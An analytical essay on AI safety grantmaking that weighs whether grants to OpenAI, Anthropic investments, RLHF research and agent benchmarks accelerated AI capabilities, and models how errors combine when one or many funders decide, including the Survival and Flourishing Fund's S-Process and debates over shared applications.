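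OpenAI also released GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, during the grant period. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, Moskovitz said that safety researchers who saw danger in the release thought "it accelerated the race, it was the starting gun". A seat on the board did not prevent the release, although OpenAI might have released the model just as early without the grant.

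### The early investors in Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, whose first large funding round raised $124 million in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round and, according to Forbes India, Moskovitz took part. These were investments, not grants, but both men are major donors to AI safety, and Anthropic presented itself as focused on safety.

Tuna told Forbes India that her husband had invested "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money". Her remark is evidence against the suspicion that he was chasing profit, but it also makes it more plausible that his investment sped up AI capabilities. If few ordinary investors expected AI companies to make a profit, Anthropic would have had more trouble replacing his money.

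Without Anthropic, its founders would probably have kept working on advanced AI somewhere else, so the question is how much having their own company sped up AI. A new competitor can push other companies to release products sooner and can sell them better tools. Moskovitz told Stratechery that all the AI labs were using Anthropic's models to write code, which he called "really crazy".

In the same interview he doubted that any lab had much of a technical lead that the others could not match. If he is right, rivals would soon have built most of what Anthropic built. But he named coding agents as a possible exception, which matters because a tool that writes software can speed up AI research.

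Defenders of the investment can cite Karnofsky's argument that the world is better off with safety-minded people inside AI companies, and they can point to the money it could bring to charity. In November 2025 Forbes India estimated the couple's stake at $500 million, and Tuna said any significant return would go to philanthropy. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion in early 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion. Anthropic has since gone public at $1.5 trillion, which raises the figure to $112 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

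That is more than 300 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. But the founders may spend much of it on other causes, and money that arrives after a dangerous system has been built may be too late to help.

The wealth also gives funders a motive to think well of the companies, and they may too readily believe that the companies' growth does little harm. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They no longer stand to gain personally, but the charitable budget still grows when Anthropic does. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of AI safety money would come once AI companies listed on the stock market.

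Moskovitz, who is also an observer on Anthropic's board, told Stratechery that people who create capabilities may be creating dangerous ones, and that he did not feel he had resolved this problem.

### Research on learning from human feedback

A chatbot that has only learned to predict text from the internet often gives useless or offensive answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one way to improve it. People compare several answers and pick the best, and a second model is trained on their choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly.

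Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, because he wanted to find out how humans could supervise AI systems. Open Philanthropy contributed to OpenAI's general budget for most of that time. Companies later used the method to train products such as GPT-4 and Claude, so critics regard it as the clearest case of safety research that made AI more profitable.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work, arguing that researchers had to get a basic method running before they could study how it failed, and that more ambitious plans for supervising AI needed the same components. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years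 is a little over four days.

Christiano gave several reasons for thinking the effect was small. Safety researchers made up a small part of a large field, and few of them were trying to make AI more powerful. Developers could instead train a chatbot to imitate good answers written by people, which he thought worked nearly as well as training on human feedback. Without human feedback, companies would have underestimated their models for longer and then caught up abruptly, which would have erased much of the delay.

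*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared two months after ChatGPT came out. One critic estimated in a reply that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The critic credited most of that to training with human feedback, which they saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3.

Christiano answered that the underlying models had improved a lot since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy for anyone to use, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. In his view, people would have found out soon, probably when GPT-4 appeared.

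Comparing two OpenAI models comes close to testing the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was modestly better. Another reader found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. OpenAI may also have changed the training data or other methods between versions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

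The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in early 2023, which behaved so aggressively towards users that the critic considered it commercially useless. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback. If that guess is right, imitation was a poor substitute for the method, and the method had mattered a great deal.

They also disagreed about who else would have developed the method. In another reply to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that he believed John Schulman's team, which he thought had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or found something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the method if someone had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. The critic added that only Anthropic, whose staff came largely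 from the same group, had set up a comparable system.

The $10 billion turned out to be less of a disagreement than it first appeared. The critic thought total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, counting what large technology companies spent on themselves. Ten billion dollars would then be an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. He converted it into time:

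| Change | Christiano's estimate of how far it brought powerful AI forward |
|---|---|
| His own work at OpenAI | A few days |
| Investment 2–5% higher in a single year | Less than a week |
| Total investment 2–5% higher | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |

The critic thought this money would do three to five times as much damage as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, which an estimate in weeks of extra investment doesn't include.

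One reader argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed the method anyway, and was harmful if they would not have. Christiano rejected both claims, replying that most science matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that a harmful side effect has to be compared with the benefits. His answer also limits his own defence, because if rivals were close behind, they would soon have produced many of the safety benefits as well as the commercial ones.

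### Grants for tests of AI agents

Open Philanthropy later invited researchers to build tests of AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) objected that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were developing agents themselves.

One grant gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a test of software engineering, led by Karthik Narasimhan, who describes his goal as building intelligent agents. Another gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a test of web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do. The test's leader, Graham Neubig, co-founded All Hands AI, a company that was building an open-source agent to write software without supervision.

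Open Philanthropy had foreseen the objection. At a webinar for applicants, its employee Max Nadeau said researchers would need to put some effort into building capable agents, because a weak agent would make the underlying model look less able than it was. He expected most of the effort to go into measurement. If the spending matched that expectation, less than $800,000 of the $1.59 million went into building agents. Open Philanthropy had also circulated a survey about the acceleration risks of these requests for proposals. Its published case for the OpenAI grant did not discuss acceleration risks.

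Developers can also use such tests to improve their agents, but AI companies that sell coding agents have a strong incentive to build their own tests even without a foundation's help. Governments and the public cannot see those private tests. A public test may therefore add more to outsiders' knowledge than to the leading companies' progress. Berger and Oehlsen argue that such knowledge is valuable because AI companies cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do until they have built it.

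Unlike the leading companies, a start-up or an open-source project may not be able to afford a good private test, so a free one could help it catch up. The Carnegie Mellon grant raises this concern more than the other grant does, because the project's leader had a company that could use the results.

The criticism shows that the people who received safety money were also trying to make agents more capable, but not that the grants helped them succeed sooner. To show that the grants sped up progress, a critic would need to identify an improvement that came from one of the tests and estimate when developers would otherwise have made it.

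### Measuring the overlap between safety and capability

These disputes would be easier to resolve if researchers could measure how much of a safety result is really an improvement in general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues combined dozens of language models' results on tests of general knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. They then compared the models' ranking by that score with their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a correlation near 0 means general ability barely predicts a model's result on the safety test.

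Many of the safety tests correlated strongly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore improve a model's safety results by making it larger, and present this as progress on safety. A foundation that rewards grantees for better results on such a test may be paying for capabilities without intending to.

However, the correlations do not measure acceleration. Larger models may give more truthful answers because they know more. If so, a strong correlation is no evidence that research on truthfulness makes models more powerful. To test whether it does, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a safety method and compare the general ability of the two versions.

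Even that experiment could miss the effect that worries critics of human feedback. They argue that the method made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and that the sales attracted investment. This could happen even if the method didn't raise a model's scores in mathematics or reasoning. Christiano himself thought that human feedback affected risk mainly by making AI more useful, and that it did little to improve the abilities that make AI dangerous.

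A weak correlation therefore justifies some confidence in a safety test, but it is a poor guarantee that a grant is harmless. Moskovitz told Stratechery that even direct safety research carries this risk, including interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. He compared it to biological research that people can use for both good and harm.

### Small grants beside industry spending

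Spending on AI data centres passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the level of 2015, according to Berger and Oehlsen. The Princeton and Carnegie Mellon grants together come to less than one-thousandth of 1% of that sum. The $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety research in 2024 comes to about 0.02%. By then several companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars were openly trying to build AI as capable as people and looking for the same improvements that a safety grant might accidentally produce. If a recent grant helped one of them, a rival would probably have found the same improvement soon anyway.

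This argument is weaker for the OpenAI grant. In 2017, organisations trying to build transformative AI accounted for very little of the billions spent on data centres. Open Philanthropy could name only two clear leaders, with Vicarious as a possible third. One of the two was OpenAI, where Open Philanthropy's $30 million was nearly four-fifths of Musk's total contribution. Anthropic was also new and had few other resources when it raised its $124 million round. An early grant can also influence who founds a company and which methods it tries first, and later spending may build on those choices.

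Spending is a poor measure of an idea's importance, though. A small team developed learning from human feedback for a tiny fraction of what companies now spend on AI, and a cheap discovery could still matter today if nobody else was close to making it. A late grant is safer mainly because more people are looking for the same discoveries, so a funder of unusual research cannot assume its grant is safe just because industry spends far more.

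The date of a grant also affects how much harm an acceleration does. Christiano argued that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did not do major harm, partly because so few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. If AI reaches a given stage a week early and then develops at its old pace, the week is lost from the period before that stage, when fewer people were working on the problem. Early grants are more likely to have sped up AI, but a week lost now would do more harm because far more researchers and officials could have used it to make AI safer.

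## How errors combine under one funder and under many

After years of argument, people still disagree about whether the OpenAI grant did good or harm, so some funders will surely misjudge the next risky proposal too. Whether a misjudgment leads to a grant depends on how many funders could pay for the project and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### One funder, five funders and a vote

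In the model behind the unilateralist's curse, a single funder, whose errors again have a standard deviation of 1, funds the harmful project worth −1 16% of the time. The same funder would reject a good project worth +1 equally often. If any one of five funders with independent errors can fund the harmful project alone, it goes ahead 58% of the time. A majority vote among the five reduces the chance of each mistake to about 3%.

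If all five funders make the same error, they always reach the same verdict, so every rule gives the same result as asking one funder, who is wrong 16% of the time.

Real funders' errors are probably partly shared and partly independent. Suppose half the variance of each funder's error comes from a common source, such as a report they have all read, and the other half is the funder's own. Each error is then √0.5 × C + √0.5 × E, where C is the same for everyone, E differs from funder to funder, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If C is +1, each funder has a 34% chance of approving the harmful project, and the chance that at least one of the five approves it is 87%. If C is −1, those chances are about 0.8% and 4%. Averaged over all values of C, the chance that at least one funder approves it is 41%.

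Each cell in the table gives the chance of funding the harmful project, then the chance of not funding the good one.

| Who has to approve | Independent errors | Half-shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single funder | 16% / 16% | 16% / 16% | 16% / 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% / 0.01% | 41% / 1.5% | 16% / 16% |
| A majority of five | 3% / 3% | 11% / 11% | 16% / 16% |
| All five | 0.01% / 58% | 1.5% / 41% | 16% / 16% |

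Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make majority voting less effective as a remedy. Majority voting makes the error rate four-fifths lower than a single funder's when errors are independent, but only a third lower when half the error is shared.

### When the harm is larger than the gain

So far both mistakes have counted equally. Suppose instead that the harmful project does several times as much harm as the good one does good, but is no easier to recognise. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, a rule's value is the chance that it funds the good project, minus the ratio of harm to benefit times the chance that it funds the harmful one. The next table shows the result for half-shared errors.

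| Harm as a multiple of the gain | A single funder | Any one of five | A majority of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.83 | +0.94 | +0.88 | +0.58 |
| 1 | +0.68 | +0.57 | +0.79 | +0.57 |
| 5 | +0.05 | −1.08 | +0.36 | +0.51 |
| 20 | −2.33 | −7.29 | −1.23 | +0.29 |

Having five funders who can each act alone works best when a bad grant only wastes a little money. Once the harm from a bad grant exceeds about 56% of the gain from a good one (38% if the funders' errors are independent), a single funder would do better. When the harm is 20 times the gain, unanimous approval is the only rule that does better than funding nothing.

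These figures apply to harms that funders underestimate. If funders could see that a project threatened 5 units of damage, their estimates would centre on −5 and hardly any would approve it.

### What a split verdict is worth

In economics, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) addresses the same problem by comparing markets with bureaucracies. It contrasts polyarchies, in which any one member can approve a project, with hierarchies, in which every member has to approve it. An inventor rejected by one company in a market can try another, whereas in a bureaucracy one office's refusal stops the project.

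If two reviewers each approve a project with probability p, and their errors are independent, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the chance that the reviewers disagree. The choice between the two systems therefore depends on whether projects with split verdicts are worth accepting on average, as Sah and Stiglitz (1985) explained in an earlier version of the paper.

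In the funder example, two funders disagree about a good project 27% of the time and about a harmful one equally often, so their disagreement is no evidence of whether a project is good or harmful. Adding a second funder that can act alone raises the chance that a harmful project gets funded from 16% to 29% and cuts the chance that a good one is missed from 16% to 2.5%. If good and harmful projects are equally common, the second funder is worth having only when the harm is smaller than the gain. That break-even point is the same when the funders tend to make the same errors.

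This counts against Lewars's preference for two Coefficient Givings over one twice the size, at least where grants could do great damage. But the result changes if funders are too strict. Suppose each funder rejects 40% of good projects and accepts only 5% of harmful ones. Two funders would then disagree about 48% of good projects and 9.5% of harmful ones, so a second funder is worthwhile until the harm is about five times the gain. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was slow to fund technical safety research, which suggests that it misses good projects. It is much harder to tell how often it accepts harmful ones, because a missed opportunity is easier to notice than a grant that backfired.

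Sah and Stiglitz also considered what happens when reviewers choose their own standards. A company in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck its decision and that other companies have already rejected some of the proposals it sees, so it sets a stricter standard. With fixed standards, a polyarchy did worse relative to a hierarchy as the share of bad proposals rose. But in one of their examples, where good and bad projects had equal stakes, the polyarchy beat the hierarchy when most proposals were bad and reviewers could choose their standards. Independent funders could get the same benefit if they became stricter as their number grew, but the experiments by Lewis and colleagues suggest that people who can act alone do not hold back enough.

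Real systems mix the two arrangements. Competing companies often have several layers of internal approval, and foundations can too. If each of five funders required two staff members to agree, and all ten people erred independently, the chance that at least one funder backed the harmful project would fall from 58% to 12%. The funders would still miss the good project only 0.2% of the time. The real improvement would be smaller, because colleagues in one office share many of their errors.

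A group can also require any number of approvals between one and all. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, found that a simple majority is best when members make both kinds of mistake equally often and the total possible gain from all the proposals equals the total possible loss. If the total possible loss is larger, the group may need more approvals. The total loss depends on both the size of each harm and how common harmful proposals are. With ten good proposals for every harmful one, a harm 50 times the gain has the same effect on the number of approvals needed as a harm five times the gain when good and harmful proposals are equally common.

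The next table shows how much more likely a good project is than a harmful one to get exactly three, four or five approvals from five funders.

| Approvals out of five | Independent errors | Half-shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| Four | 149 times | 6 times |
| Five | about 4,200 times | 39 times |

If good and harmful proposals are equally common, each figure is also the largest ratio of harm to gain at which the group should go ahead. Unanimous support from five funders who share half their error is weaker evidence than four approvals and one refusal from funders who err independently.

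Sah and Stiglitz noted that if reviews cost nothing, an organisation could reach perfect decisions by adding more and more reviewers. That works only when the reviewers' errors are independent. With half-shared errors, a majority of even a million funders would back the harmful project about 8% of the time, because voting doesn't cancel the errors they share.

### Funders with different tastes for risk

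Funders who agree on the facts can still disagree because they weigh gains and losses differently. In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026) worked out what preferences a group appears to have when its members differ in this way. They turned each member's preferences into a chance of approving a given outcome, combined those chances under the group's rule, and then found the preferences that would make a single person behave the same way.

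In one example, two people consider a bet that will either gain or lose 10. The first values an outcome x at 5 + x, and the second values it at −5 + 3x. When both have to approve, the group acts as if the loss were worth −40 and the gain +15, so it needs at least a 73% chance of winning, because 40 / (40 + 15) is about 0.73. When either can approve, the group acts as if the loss were worth −5 and the gain +40, so it accepts a chance of winning as low as 11%.

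Alone, the first person would need a 25% chance and the second a 58% chance. Each rule therefore makes the group more extreme than either of its members. In a similar example, Csaszar and Eklund found that adding members made the group even more cautious when approval had to be unanimous, and even bolder when any one member could approve.

The size of the gap depends on how the model treats the bet. Csaszar and Eklund calculated the group's value for each outcome separately and then averaged those values. If each person instead judged the whole bet before voting, the group would accept at about 25% when either person could approve alone and at about 58% when both had to approve. The voting rule would still matter a lot, but the group would be no more extreme than its members.

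Csaszar and Eklund also looked at members who want opposite things, such as an academic department in which one faction prefers theorists and the other prefers empirical researchers. When both sides have to agree, only candidates near the middle have much chance, and in their example even the most acceptable candidate is approved only about 20% of the time. When either side can approve a candidate alone, those at the extremes do best. AI safety funders who disagree about whether a policy helps or harms are in a similar position. If one thinks strict regulation would prevent a catastrophe and another thinks it would cause one, they may fund opposing campaigns when each can act alone.

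### How many separate judgments AI safety has

The field has features of both the one-funder and the many-funder cases. Economists often measure concentration by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares. Using the *AI safety funder bulletin*'s forecasts for 2026, this gives about 2.4 for Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, so their money is as concentrated as if it came from two or three funders of equal size.

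Cheap projects can try one funder after another, while expensive ones may have only one realistic main funder. Even so, some large grants depend on a second funder. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. Each extra dollar from another donor can then allow Coefficient Giving's main funder, Good Ventures, to give roughly one more. Needing two funders to agree before these grantees can grow protects against harmful grants but makes it easier to lose good ones.

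But the second opinion may not be independent. Coefficient Giving's staff advise more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. If those donors follow the advice, they add money without adding separate judgments. Coefficient Giving says that Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors independently of it, and the fund was already supporting technical safety research while Coefficient Giving held back. The funders' errors are therefore not identical.

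Separate funders may still have a lot in common. A census posted on a forum for effective altruists examined the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five funders: Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It relied on LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, and found nobody who had made grants for a foundation outside effective altruism. One person had spent a decade as head of fundraising for mainstream charities, three had worked for a few years as team leaders or front-line staff, and two had briefly held unrelated jobs.

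The census comes from a critic who had run an AI policy advocacy group and complained that funders never told it what results they expected. It is a list of careers, and people with similar careers can disagree about a grant. Still, the typical path it describes would tend to produce shared errors. Within the movement, a person does a few years of AI safety research, runs or helps to build a small organisation, becomes a grantmaker and later manages other grantmakers. People on this path learn how to judge proposals mostly from one another. An AI governance funder with poor methods may never find out, whereas a malaria funder will eventually see the problem in the number of cases.

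The author had earlier counted about four people who work in an academic style for every political advocate on the grantmaking teams. If that is right, the funders may well agree about a research proposal for good reasons but all miss the same political danger in a campaign.

Comparing different funders' scores for the same applications would show how often they agree, but not whether they gave a project the same high score because it is good or because they made the same mistake. Only the project's real effects could show that, and in AI safety those effects are seldom visible. Nobody can therefore say with confidence whether the half-shared column is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

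### Money from Anthropic's founders and staff

The number of funders could soon grow considerably. Anthropic's co-founders held about $99 billion of its shares in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The 80% they have pledged to give away was worth $112 billion at the company's IPO price in November, the Associated Press reported. One per cent of that would exceed Coefficient Giving's forecast spending on AI safety for 2026.

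Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at the same price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company matches employees' donations at up to three to one. Anthropic itself describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable, and all of these sums rise and fall with the share price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health or animal welfare.

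How this affects the field's errors depends on who makes the decisions. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, names Coefficient Giving, Longview, Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project as likely beneficiaries because they advise donors or run funds for them. If most of the money goes through these organisations, a few teams will make much larger bets. If employees choose their own grants, the field could gain hundreds of donors, each able to pay for a cheap project alone. Suppose 100 of them considered the same harmful project, worth −1, and shared half their error. The chance that at least one would fund it is 84%, compared with 41% for five funders.

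Many of these donors would also resemble the existing funders. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has written that many of its staff are socially integrated into the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations to groups that review AI companies' safety claims.

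The donors may also have a bias in common, because owning shares in the company gives them a motive to think well of it and to avoid critics who want to stop it. According to Transformer, it is reasonable to suspect that little of the money will reach groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. If the donors do share this bias, a vote among a thousand of them would not remove it. A single large donor with no stake in an AI company might do more to correct it.

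## Whether funders consult each other and whether it helps

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, sharing information before deciding prevents most harmful grants. In practice, this works only if a funder who rejects a dangerous proposal tells the next funder why. AI safety funders have several ways to do this, but they often find it easier to forward an application than to share their doubts about it.

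### What funders tell each other

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that it may show their proposals to other funders who might want to pay for the work. It won't share its evaluations more widely without the applicant's permission. The form asks for permission before applicants know the result, so some may agree to share an evaluation that turns out badly. But applicants can refuse, and those who expect the harshest criticism have the most reason to refuse.

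Before it closed, the Long-Term Future Fund published its reasons for making grants. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes the managers' process as "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion". The manager most excited about a grant wrote the public explanation, so other donors could read the best case for each successful proposal. The explanations did not cover rejected proposals, so a donor who later received one would have learned nothing about it from them.

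### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Some details below come from the 2021 round, and the software has changed since.

1. The fund and its donors choose evaluators, called recommenders. The main round in 2026 had places for six on its main track and three on each of two specialised tracks.
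2. Recommenders skim every eligible application and study some of them more closely.
3. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each extra dollar would do. In 2021 the curve had three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the decline in between.
4. The recommenders meet several times to discuss the applications, and revise their curves as they change their minds.
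5. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much money to entrust to each.
6. The software hands out the money in small steps, which were $1,000 each in 2021. At each step, it picks a recommender using the donor's curves, gives the money to that recommender's best remaining option, and lowers the value of giving more to the same place.
7. The donor makes final adjustments and can still fund projects that the process did not endorse.

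Suppose two recommenders, Ann and Ben, control equal amounts. Ann thinks the first $1,000 for a campaign would do 10 units of good, which makes it her favourite. Ben thinks it would do 20 units of harm. Ann's money goes to the campaign anyway, because Ben's estimates affect only his own share. The campaign gets the same amount whether Ben considers it dangerous or just useless. The average of their estimates is −5, so a process that used the average would not fund the campaign.

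The Survival and Flourishing Fund is designed to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. In 2025, for example, it recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. All but $46,000 came from the three recommenders on one specialised track. The others may have had different favourites or expected their colleagues to fund the institute, so this does not show that they objected.

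This design exposes the fund to the unilateralist's curse. If six recommenders with independent errors each backed anything they rated above zero, at least one would back a harmful project worth −1 about 65% of the time. A tight budget helps because projects then have to compete for money. If recommenders backed only projects they rated above +1, the chance would fall to about 13%. A recommender from 2021 recalled that money was so plentiful that applicants mostly had to convince one person their project was better than nothing. According to *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, many strong applicants had by then outgrown what the fund could give them.

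Recommenders can also talk each other out of a grant. In 2021 some of them wanted to fund several organisations that others thought harmful, and many of those organisations received nothing. Nobody knows whether the abandoned grants would have done harm. Tallinn has said that sign uncertainty often comes up in the fund's debates.

The 2021 round began with a rule that a single objection would keep a grant off the public list but not block its funding. The recommenders unanimously dropped the rule because anyone who did not object would have seemed to approve. In 2025, recommenders could instead publicly disown a grant. At least two disowned a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio and at least one disowned a $30,000 recommendation for Zig Zag Technology, but both recommendations stood.

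The fund gives some weight to the group's average opinion. In 2025 it added a simulated recommender, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves were the average of everyone else's. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended, or about a tenth.

### Checks on people who can give alone

The roughly 40 people who make the fund's fast grants usually decide before the recommenders do. The recommenders then evaluate the same organisations, and the fund subtracts the fast grant from the amount they recommend. If the fast grant was larger, the organisation keeps the excess. In 2025 the excess totalled $590,000, about 8% of the fast-grant money that went to organisations on the final list. The later review can show that one person gave too much, but only after the grant has been made.

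In 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp, which helps carry out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, added a check for disputed cases. It asked a panel of outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, according to the fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). The panel's opinions are not binding, but the company uses them when deciding whether to refuse a grant as too risky. The company had at first told recommenders that the panel could veto grants, a mistake for which its chief executive took responsibility.

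Nine organisations take part, and four have let the company publish their names. Three of the four (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) were on the fund's 2025 list of recommended grantees. They know the field well, but they may compete with the applicants they judge and may want to stay on good terms with the fund.

The company usually tells recommenders how many organisations were for and against a grant. It shows individual answers only to its own staff and the donors, so that organisations can speak freely. A recommender who hears that six organisations oppose a grant may not know why, or whether all six have the same concern.

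### The argument over a shared application

In 2023 Kat Woods of Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, offered to show each application to more than 50 funders. She wanted to help people who gave up after one rejection, because even the best funders make mistakes. After FTX collapsed, Nonlinear had shared applications with about 30 donors, who together gave roughly $500,000.

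*Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* reproduces the argument that followed. Claire Zabel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, replied that a substantial fraction of the rejected applications she saw seemed likely to do net harm, not just to be poor value. If those applicants asked enough funders, one would eventually say yes.

Woods answered that Nonlinear would probably set up channels where funders could discuss applicants and see each other's doubts. She said the donors were already giving on their own, often without knowing what anyone else thought, and that large funders could also overlook dangers or raise false alarms. She guessed that a majority of 100 well-informed people with the same goals would rarely call an idea harmful.

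Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund, had a different impression. He thought a good share of what the existing funders turned down was either harmful in their view or unlikely to achieve much. Another participant complained that people had used warnings about harm to concentrate decisions around Open Philanthropy, which had itself supported OpenAI. That is a reason for other people to check the warnings, but it doesn't show that the warnings are wrong.

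One critic worried most about entrepreneurs used to taking risks, who might pay for projects without thinking about the damage. The critic was happy for the large, cautious funders to share a database, but did not want every proposal sent to everyone. The critic also feared that FTX's Future Fund had supported many little-noticed projects that added to AI hype or damaged relations with people the field needed to reach. Another participant praised that fund's regranting programme for finding good projects whose founders would never have applied anywhere.

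The critic's alternative was a trusted third party that would record every rejection. A funder considering a project could ask who had turned it down, and the third party would put the funders in touch. This would keep risky proposals away from careless donors. However, a careless donor who found such a proposal some other way would probably not ask.

Another participant suggested that three randomly chosen evaluators check each application, and that the network refuse to circulate it if all three expected net harm. Without this check, the project worth −1 is almost certain to get funded if there are 50 funders who err independently. Three evaluators of the same ability would cut its chance of getting money through the network to about 40%, and they would block a good project worth +1 less than 1% of the time.

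In *Nonlinear Network Information Session*, Woods later presented the first funding round as a success and described plans for more. This is some evidence that applicants found money. To judge Zabel's objection, we would also need to know how many of the funded projects other funders had considered harmful, and whether anyone had warned the donors.

### Why funders keep their doubts to themselves

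Several participants doubted that funders would write frank warnings where dozens of people could read them. These warnings are often about the applicant. A funder may like an idea but think the applicant is dishonest, or likely to do the job so badly that nobody else gets to try. The more people read such a comment, the more likely it is to reach the applicant. One participant imagined a funder thinking, "I would gain nothing from giving negative feedback, and that person might hate me."

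People who publish their opinions can also stay silent about the worst cases. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* omits organisations without comment when its author thinks they would be a poor choice within their own area or that his full opinion would not help them. Readers cannot tell whether he had doubts about a missing organisation or never looked at it.

Funders may also not know whether a project they rejected would be harmful. Suppose a foundation supports only projects worth at least 10 units. After an hour's reading, its staff are confident that a project is worth between −5 and +5. They can reject it without finding out whether it would do good or harm, and further research would take time away from grants they might make.

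Explaining decisions can take a small fund a lot of time. The Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and funded 263, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. If each careful explanation took an hour, explaining the other 615 decisions would have taken one person about 15 working weeks.

A funder's refusal is hard for other donors to use unless it comes with a reason. Suppose a quarter of rejected applications would do harm. A donor who avoids every rejected application passes up three harmless projects for every harmful one avoided. Suppose the funders who rejected them also mark 80% of the harmful ones as dangerous, and wrongly mark 10% of the others. Almost three-quarters of the marked applications would then be harmful, compared with about 7% of the unmarked ones. Even a crude, fallible warning would let the donor consider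 most of the harmless projects without taking on much more risk.

### When later funders copy the first

Sharing opinions can also make things worse if funders copy each other. Suppose 15 funders judge a proposal in turn, and each has private evidence that is right 75% of the time. Each funder sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons behind them, and follows its own evidence when undecided.

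If the first two funders agree, the third should join them even if its own evidence supports the opposite verdict, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth funder therefore learns nothing new from the third verdict, so it and every later funder should also join. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two funders start again. The group settles on the wrong answer about 10% of the time. An outsider may see more than a dozen funders in agreement when only two of them contributed any evidence.

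If all 15 funders write down their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time.

Foundations that renew grants to the same organisation every year face a similar problem. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) models people who keep receiving private evidence and can see each other's choices but not each other's evidence. Even perfectly rational people can all stick with a wrong choice for a long time while each one's own evidence points the other way, because they treat the others' choices as a sign that the others know better.

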